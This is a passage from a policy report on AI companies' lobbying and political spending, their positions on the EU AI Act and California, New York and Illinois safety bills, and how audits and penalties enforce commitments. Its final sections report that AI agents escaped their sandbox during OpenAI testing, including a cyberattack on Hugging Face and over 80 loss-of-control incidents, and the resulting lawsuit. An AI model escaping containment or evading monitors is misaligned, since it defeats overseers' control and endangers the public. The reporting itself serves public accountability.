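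Other differences between published totals come from mixing up promises, donations and spending. The largest figure below is from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), and the $140 million is from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Donations by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits |
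| Over $140 million | What Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April |
| About $117 million | Midterm spending by both networks, using Public First's own figure for itself |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $75.8 million | What Leading the Future's three super PACs had reported raising by July |

The $117 million is probably higher than the $79 million because it includes state races, money passed to other groups and some spending by nonprofits. For example, UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law and won a seat in Congress.

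By its own count, Public First, the network that favours more regulation, spent at least as much as its rival in the midterms. That contradicts Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". AI companies are divided on regulation, unlike the leading tobacco companies, which acted together. But Public First depends heavily on one developer, Anthropic, and its critics suspect that the rules it supports would suit Anthropic's business.

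### Does money buy policy?

Campaign Legal Center argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. Research on political money gives a more complicated answer.

If political donations reliably bought laws worth billions, companies should give far more than they do. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of how donations affected legislators' votes. In three out of four cases, donations had either no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected one. The paper concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as people give to charity. AI companies also spend little on lobbying compared with what is at stake. Nvidia spent $2.2 million in a quarter when the stock market valued it at about $6 trillion.

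Their review is limited because it came before the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which opened the way to super PACs, and because it concentrated on recorded votes. Money could also affect which bills reach a vote and what they contain. If Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them, studies that look for changed votes would miss most of what lobbying achieves.

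Donations seem to help donors get meetings with congressional officials. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. They chose at random which offices would be told that these members were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices had been told. Because the offices were chosen at random, this information must have caused the difference. The experiment covered one group and one bill, and it didn't test whether the meetings changed any decisions.

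Access to lawmakers doesn't always turn into profit. *Quid Pro Quo?* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) examined very close elections, in which luck largely decides the winner. Companies that had donated to the narrow winner did no better on the stock market than those that had donated to the narrow loser. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of donors with non-donors, because politically active companies differ from others in many ways. The result suggests that getting a favored candidate elected is usually worth little to a company. But corporate PACs donate much less than AI super PACs spend, so the result may not fully apply to super PACs.

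Lobbying on particular laws looks more profitable. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated that energy companies' spending barely changed the chance that a policy would pass, yet earned an average return of over 130 percent. A small effect can be profitable when the stakes are large. If a rule would cost a company $2 billion, spending $1 million to cut its chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points saves $2 million on average, twice what the company spent. Yet the spending will almost certainly not change whether the rule passes. This helps explain why a company might lobby every year with few visible results.

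Stopping a federal law is easier than passing one. Public First's side has to get a bill through the House, usually win 60 votes in the Senate and get past a possible veto. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, stressed the 60-vote requirement after the election. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, so a company that wants no new law needs to keep only a few senators doubtful.

### When officials depend on companies for knowledge

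Political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business gets its way most easily on technical subjects that voters ignore. When the public starts paying attention, politicians have more to lose by siding with companies, and expertise counts for less.

Voters care a lot about some AI issues, such as data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the day of the midterms, according to Stan. Money could do little against opposition that strong. Far fewer people have an opinion on whether a developer should have to report losing control of a model when nobody gets hurt, the question addressed in the late amendments to California's SB 53.

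On questions like that, a company's explanation may matter more than its donations. Officials deciding where to set a reporting threshold need to know how often models misbehave in testing, what monitoring costs and which incidents nearly became serious. The developers hold most of that information. Without saying anything false, they can push the rule in their favour by describing the cost of reporting in detail and the near misses only in general terms. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study worried about such results, including weak rules and rules that overemphasise some goals at the expense of others.

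On some issues, another industry has the money and motive to check AI companies' claims. The Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, largely to defend copyright against AI developers. No industry's sales depend on preventing an AI catastrophe in the way that record companies' sales depend on copyright. Campaign groups and academics check some claims about catastrophic risk, but they have fewer staff and usually can't see unreleased models.

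Legislators could depend less on industry expertise by employing more experts of their own. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment for this purpose, but stopped funding it in 1995. The new House caucus plans to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions, drawing on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. Industry contacts could provide answers within hours, but some may work for the company whose model malfunctioned.

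## Which AI laws have the companies supported and opposed?

A company's letters about a bill show what it wanted more clearly than its lobbying totals do. The leading developers have taken positions on most of the main AI laws since 2022. They often disagreed with each other, and OpenAI in particular changed its position.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Its strictest duties applied to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire. Some lawmakers later wanted to treat general-purpose models as high-risk too. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, according to documents that Time published in 2023. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the duties should fall on whoever used a model for a high-risk purpose.

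The final 2024 law gave the companies part of what they wanted. It does not automatically classify general-purpose models as high-risk, but it gives developers of the most powerful ones separate safety duties. OpenAI's paper shows what the company asked for, but not that its lobbying changed the text, because France and Germany were also pressing for lighter rules on general-purpose models.

When the Commission published its code of practice for those duties in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

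In June 2026 the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into products to August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* also mentions media reports of lobbying by American and European technology companies, and pressure from Washington.

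Lobbying may have contributed to the delay, but the official reason for it was real. A lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* considered the original deadline practically impossible to meet. The delay did not satisfy everyone who thinks the Act demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels mainly bought itself time. The delay did little to loosen the rules on catastrophic risk, because it left in place the safety duties for the most powerful general-purpose models.

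### SB 1047, the California bill that failed

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The final version would have required developers to adopt safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and made the developers easier to sue if a model caused a disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote letters about the bill on August 21.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill. It argued that frontier AI was a matter of national security, so the federal government should regulate it, and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It cited the voluntary commitments it had made to the White House the year before as evidence of federal progress. OpenAI was thus offering its own pledge as a reason not to pass a law, as the theory of forestalling regulation predicts.

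OpenAI's position on SB 1047 was also hard to reconcile with Sam Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, when he favoured a government agency that would license the most capable models. SB 1047 required no licence. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), which supported the bill, called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". OpenAI could reply that it had wanted federal licensing, but Congress was not close to creating it.

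Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It had earlier offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and it reported that they had adopted many of its amendments and rejected many others. Legislators had removed a proposed agency, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. This is the best evidence of a developer's influence on the text of an American AI bill, because Anthropic described its requests and Wiener publicly credited the company for some of the changes.

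Some of those requests would not have made the public safer. Anthropic, the developer friendliest to the bill, wanted to weaken some of its safeguards. It still objected to how quickly developers would have to report incidents, and to whistleblower protections it thought were broad enough to be abused.

Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint. Elon Musk supported the bill. It also had opponents outside the AI industry, including Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee. OpenAI quoted at length from her letter against the bill (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

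Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, which could give people a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress didn't act, which contradicts OpenAI's main argument. The companies may have swayed him in private, but the public record shows only that they opposed the bill and he then vetoed it.

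### SB 53 and the laws that followed it

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which mostly required disclosure. In August OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed Europe's code of practice. OpenAI had done both, so it would have met California's requirements without doing more. It also asked the state to spare smaller developers.

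Within weeks, a legislative committee removed the bill's requirement for outside audits and raised its revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a commentary critical of OpenAI. The timing is the only evidence linking OpenAI's letter to these changes. The company's announcement of the letter didn't mention audits, and the higher threshold helped companies much smaller than OpenAI. A provision in the final law that lets the state accept a federal standard for reporting incidents in place of its own is closer to OpenAI's request. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

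New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called it too broad and warned that it could impose huge fines on smaller companies for minor breaches. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, disputed this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating a version much closer to SB 53. She cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

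In Illinois, OpenAI at first supported a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees complained, it withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Anthropic also endorsed SB 315, and Governor JB Pritzker had signed it by July 6, 2026, according to Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026).

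Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) quotes the journalist Rebecca Kern saying that both companies helped to shape the New York and Illinois laws. The quote doesn't show which clauses they changed. Illinois requires the yearly independent audits that California had dropped, so the companies' involvement didn't always lead to a weaker law.

OpenAI went further in August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, when it asked California to add monitoring duties to SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that it was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the law. The headline slightly overstates the reversal, because OpenAI's 2025 letter never named SB 53, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* points out. But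 the letter did ask for OpenAI to count as already compliant, which was in effect a request for the law not to apply to it.

OpenAI's political chief, Chris Lehane, calls its new approach "reverse federalism", meaning that similar state laws can become a national standard before Congress acts. Stan (2026) argues in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI has consistently aimed to help write the rules, wherever that happens. This explains its record better than calling it "for" or "against" regulation.

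### The attempts to override state laws

Federal preemption means that a federal law or rule overrides state laws. It could replace them with a national standard or with nothing. The first major attempt in Congress, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, would have replaced them with very little.

| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
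| December 2025 | Executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws and threatening states' broadband funds | In effect, but cannot itself repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | White House framework asking Congress to act | Congress has not enacted it |
| July 1, 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal that federal rules override conflicting state laws | Still a proposal |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, which would set national safety rules | In committee; a sponsor is revising it |

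OpenAI had suggested a version of this trade in March 2025, when it told the White House that companies could voluntarily share information with the government in return for relief from state rules. Google also asked for federal preemption of state rules on frontier AI development. In June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium as too blunt.

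The 99–1 vote overstates opposition to the moratorium, because some senators who wanted one, including its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Cruz soon returned to the idea, and supporters tried unsuccessfully to put preemption in the annual defence bill.

Trump then issued an executive order. His March framework was narrower than the moratorium in some ways, because it left in place general laws that protect children and consumers. But it said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). This restriction would have covered the frontier safety laws.

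Lawsuits may also have weakened Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which concerned discrimination by AI systems. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits probably added pressure, but the governor had wanted changes since he signed the original act, and legislators had already delayed it.

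The most serious bill in Congress began in June 2026 as a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, and imposed audits and safety duties on the largest developers. BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council, two trade groups whose members include Microsoft, supported the draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Unions and consumer groups criticized its limits on state regulation.

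The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which states could exceed. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, a state could still require a report within three days. The original bill would block that state rule.

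Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, so they have little reason to accept the earlier version now. A federal floor would only partly solve the problem for companies that want a single national rule, because each state could still add its own requirements.

### Are conflicting state laws a real problem?

The technology trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. If federal rules overrode the state ones, the group estimates, the federal budget would be about $600 billion better off over the years to 2035. Most of that, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and it depends on CCIA's assumption that preemption would speed up the adoption of AI.

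*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1 and found a shift towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection. Few of these laws set rules for how frontier developers test models, so the total is little evidence of whether state laws conflict.

Some laws do conflict. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, gives the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect to do so. He also warns that definitions that differ between states could force small companies out of some of them. These are good reasons to coordinate rules for consumer products, and different definitions of a frontier model would raise costs too.

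The patchwork argument is much weaker against the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, because the New York and Illinois laws are partly based on California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and California usually gives 15 days, but a company that meets New York's deadline also meets California's. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that there was no evidence companies couldn't comply with existing state laws, and the companies have not published a compliance record that shows otherwise.

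### China, early standards and open models

OpenAI argued in 2025 that Chinese developers were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if those laws slowed their competitors. This argument is strong against a rule that would delay a model for months, but weak against disclosure rules, which cost little compared with training a frontier model. Anthropic told Newsom that companies like itself could probably manage the burden of even SB 1047, a much stricter bill. China also has its own rules, including security assessments for many public chatbots.

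The prediction that regulation would drive developers away looks doubtful so far. SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. This doesn't disprove OpenAI's warning about SB 1047, because SB 53 is much less strict.

A better argument is that detailed standards would come too early. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called SB 1047's requirements premature. Anthropic made the point more carefully, explaining that methods for reducing AI risk still resembled scientific research. If legislators had fixed a list of tests in 2024, companies might now be running tests that no longer reveal anything. Europe's unfinished standards show that setting detailed standards early is a real problem.

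But this argument supports a flexible law rather than no law. Anthropic wanted the law to require companies to write safety plans and tell the truth about them, while letting them decide the details. It wrote in August 2024 that more detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, so the companies can't rely on the argument for much longer without saying what is still missing.

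SB 1047 was especially difficult for developers of open models, such as Meta, which publish the weights for anyone to download. Meta could not have recalled a model after publishing it, or stopped strangers from removing its safeguards. If Meta had been liable for what they did, it might have stopped publishing its models, which would have hurt the universities and start-ups that build on free models.

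Wiener responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies of a model under the developer's control. He also made anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the new version. Those changes solved part of the problem, but a disagreement about risk remained, because the developer's inability to recall an open model also makes a dangerous one harder to contain. SB 53 avoided much of the dispute because, according to the California State Assembly analysis, it doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down.

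### Do big developers want laws that burden small ones?

Critics suspect that leading companies supported safety laws in order to burden start-ups. If so, these companies should want size thresholds low enough to cover start-ups, and the richest companies should be the most enthusiastic about the laws.

| Law or bill | Main size threshold | Supporters | Opponents or critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Over $100 million to train a model | Anthropic, with doubts; Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
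| SB 53 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI, indirectly |
| RAISE Act, as signed | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Anthropic, OpenAI | Group backed by Andreessen Horowitz |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of large frontier models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Group backed by Andreessen Horowitz |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | BSA, Information Technology Industry Council | Unions, consumer groups |

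The evidence mostly goes against this theory. The thresholds exempt nearly all start-ups, and California raised its threshold while debating the bill. Google and Meta objected to SB 1047, even though they could have afforded to comply more easily than anyone else. Anthropic, which had far less revenue, gave the bill qualified support.

Andreessen Horowitz, which presents itself as a defender of start-ups, backs a group that opposed the New York and Illinois laws. Those laws do not directly hurt small companies now, but the firm may have other reasons to oppose them. Investors in a start-up hope that it will one day earn more than $500 million, which would bring it under the laws, and the firm also owns part of OpenAI, which they already cover. Start-ups could also suffer indirectly if a law discouraged large companies from publishing open models.

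The idea of raising rivals' costs fits better when the rivals are other large developers. Diario TI reports that by August 18, 2026, OpenAI had extended its own monitoring in response to the Hugging Face attack. Days later, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring from every large developer. Anthropic already had a safety framework when it praised SB 1047 for making others adopt one. Such a law may still benefit the public, because it stops careless companies from saving money by skipping a precaution.

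The simpler theory, that companies resist rules that cost them money, explains more of the record. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have exposed developers to lawsuits, and became more supportive of legislation as legislators moved towards disclosure. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) also supported SB 1119, a California bill on children's safety with chatbots, a subject that barely affects how it trains frontier models. The main exception is its support for audits in Illinois and monitoring in California, which in both cases came after strong public or employee pressure.

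### Greg Brockman's signature and donation

Greg Brockman signed the White House Accord as OpenAI's president, though he and his wife had earlier given $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters reported the contrast in October in *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to counter Leading the Future, accused industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation" while funding its opponents.

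OpenAI replied that the gift was personal. It had said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 2026) that it had given nothing to super PACs, did not direct Leading the Future, and had no view into that group's operations. Brockman's spokesperson declined to comment to Reuters, but Brockman had written in 2025 that being in favour of AI "does not mean being anti-regulation".

Nothing public shows that OpenAI itself paid, although Nathan Leamer, the head of a nonprofit tied to the network, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project and that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI both deny that OpenAI gave money, and Leamer may have been treating Brockman and OpenAI as the same donor. But OpenAI confirmed that Lehane, its political chief, was consulted when the network was starting. OpenAI's reply is therefore probably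 accurate about the money but incomplete about the company's connection to the group.

The Accord is voluntary, so someone who opposes strict laws can consistently sign it and fund Leading the Future, and may even hope that the Accord will make such laws unnecessary. The gift conflicts more directly with OpenAI's support for state safety laws. Leading the Future and its nonprofit ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption in 2025, then spent millions against Bores. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act in 2026, after OpenAI had begun to present it as a model for national rules. Transformer notes that the two organisations' positions moved in the same direction at about the same time, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI directed the change.

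### Did the other companies act as they spoke?

Microsoft has contradicted itself most sharply. Its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, warned in June 2025 that blocking state rules would hold AI back. That same month, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft's lobbyists were seeking the moratorium. A year later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that the United States was regulating AI without clear rules, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026). Yet the moratorium would have removed state rules before Congress had agreed on any to replace them.

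Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in 2020 that AI was too important not to regulate. The company signed Europe's code and the Accord, but it raised concerns about SB 1047, sought preemption and helped Meta fund a committee for California's legislative elections. Google could defend these actions as support for a single national standard, but not its lobbyists' reported push for the moratorium.

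Meta has been more consistent, mostly because it has promised less. It objected to SB 1047, refused to sign Europe's code and prepared to spend heavily on state elections. It signed the Accord, which committed it to safety controls but didn't commit it to supporting a law that would require them.

Anthropic's political spending matches its public statements more closely than the other companies' spending does. It supported SB 53 and, in its own name, funded Public First's nonprofit, which opposes federal preemption. But Anthropic benefits from laws modelled on safeguards it already has, and it asked California for slower incident reporting and narrower whistleblower protections. When drafting a bill, legislators should check Anthropic's proposed amendments as carefully as they check Meta's objections.

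## Do outside audits, penalties and liability make companies keep their commitments?

An outside auditor is supposed to catch a company that breaks its promises, but the company often chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

From 1996, Gujarat required many heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator bar auditors who filed false reports. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants paid an average of about 24,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

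For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. They picked about half the plants at random and randomly assigned each of those an auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

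Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke. When engineers measured the smoke, 59 percent of the readings were above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant was within the limit. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

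The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up, though capping the most extreme readings roughly halves the estimate. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so plants just over them had little reason to improve. Those penalties included cutting off water or electricity, which the regulator had done to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study.

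The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect.

### Who should choose, pay and recheck AI auditors?

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The AI company |
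| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The AI company, if it hires on ordinary terms |
| Who rechecks the work | Nobody routinely | Independent engineers | Nobody has to |
| Who can punish a bad result | The state regulator | The state regulator | Nobody |

The Accord's audit system is closer to the one that failed in Gujarat than to the one that worked, because a company that dislikes a report can still choose a different evaluator next time, and every evaluator knows it. This doesn't mean the groups now inside Anthropic and OpenAI are dishonest. METR in particular can publish its conclusions about Anthropic without the company's approval, which the Gujarat auditors couldn't do.

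A government could copy most of the Gujarat system. An agency could keep a list of qualified auditors, charge each frontier developer a fee and assign the auditors at random. A second team could then repeat a random fifth of the tests. The random assignment would need some limits, since an expert in biological weapons can't necessarily judge whether a model is deceiving its monitors.

Rechecking auditors' work would be the hardest part of the Gujarat approach to copy for AI. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same smokestack again, but AI auditors often have to judge dangers that have no agreed measure. Repeating a test can show that the first auditor ran it honestly, but it can't show that the test measures the danger in question.

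Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative that might help, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. An agency could plant 20 flaws in a copy of a company's monitoring system. An auditor who found 18 would deserve more trust than one who found five, even if nobody knew how many real flaws the system had.

### When do companies follow through on a promise to police themselves?

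Some companies keep their promises without a new auditor. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial sites under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. They examined which sites improved their compliance after committing to find and report their own violations, which federal policy rewarded with lower penalties.

Sites were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on a company's own sense of obligation but can't replace enforcement backed by penalties.

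Toffel and Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that accidental toxic releases fell on average at sites that had committed to policing themselves. The evidence was strong for sites with clean records, but sites with worse records showed no sign of improvement. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of the sites that had made the commitment, which saves inspectors' time but is a mistake if the company is careless.

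These studies are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because companies chose whether to commit. Still, the studies suggest that voluntary commitments work best for the companies that least need them. The finding about threats also gives reason to doubt recent AI pledges, since people at some AI companies said they were cooperating with the government partly to avoid harsher measures.

### How do the new laws make frameworks binding?

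California, New York and the European Union have all turned parts of the voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Who enforces it | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
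| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, enforceable for these models since August 2, 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

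The EU's code of practice explains how a developer can meet its duties under the AI Act. A company that signs the code promises to write a safety framework, carry out risk assessments before releasing a model and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. A company that breaks the code risks a penalty only if it has also broken the Act.

California mostly enforces the frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. A large developer must review its framework every year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and can face a penalty for not following it. But the developer can still weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. If a framework requires a pause at a certain danger level, the company would break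 the law by ignoring that rule, but might not if it deleted the rule first.

A company can also leave its most demanding promises out of the compliance framework that the law covers. Anthropic published a separate framework for California's law in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The law therefore did not stop it from dropping its pause promise from that policy two months later. Enforcement may also lead companies to put less in writing, because the state could punish them for breaking any specific promise in the compliance framework.

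Companies have less freedom to rewrite their own rules in Europe. A company that signs the code must explain changes to its framework and send the new version to the AI Office. More importantly, the Act's duty to reduce serious risks still applies after the changes, so the Commission can argue that the new framework isn't good enough. California's attorney general can't easily do that under SB 53.

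### Are the penalties large enough?

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the company's gain from breaking the rule. The developer in the launch example gained $1 billion by releasing its model a month early. At $1 million per violation, California would have to prove 1,000 violations to cancel that gain.

According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Even the original maximum would have been only 1% of a $1 billion gain.

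The EU's maximum fine is much higher for a large company. If the developer had yearly revenue of $50 billion, the Commission could fine it up to $1.5 billion. The expected fine would exceed the $1 billion gain if the chance of paying the full amount was more than two in three. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, which could cost the developer more than the fine.

Small fines can still get companies to publish required documents, because a company has little reason to risk even a $1 million fine and bad publicity to avoid publishing one. Such fines are much less likely to make a company give up a profitable launch.

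### What have governments enforced so far?

By early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have paid a penalty under any of these laws. In the biggest American case, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies mainly on older laws, the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes.

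SB 53's reporting duty did not help the state because the attack fell below its threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its models escaped.

The state claims that OpenAI told the public its experiments were under strict control while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. If a court agrees, companies could be liable for false safety promises even when no law required them to make any. That would give voluntary commitments some legal force, but it might also lead companies to promise less.

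Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents". According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but not all of these incidents were necessarily cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

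California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the penalties would total $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, but the more serious threats to OpenAI are orders to change how it tests its models and to give up profits from unlawful conduct.

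An investigation can also produce information that a voluntary scheme might not. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and complained in November that the company still had not answered its detailed questions, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. A state can ask a judge to order an answer, whereas an auditor could only complain or leave. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena of its own in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

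The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it has only asked the companies for information. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission received their replies on November 24 and wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies and how the developers have changed their risk assessments since.

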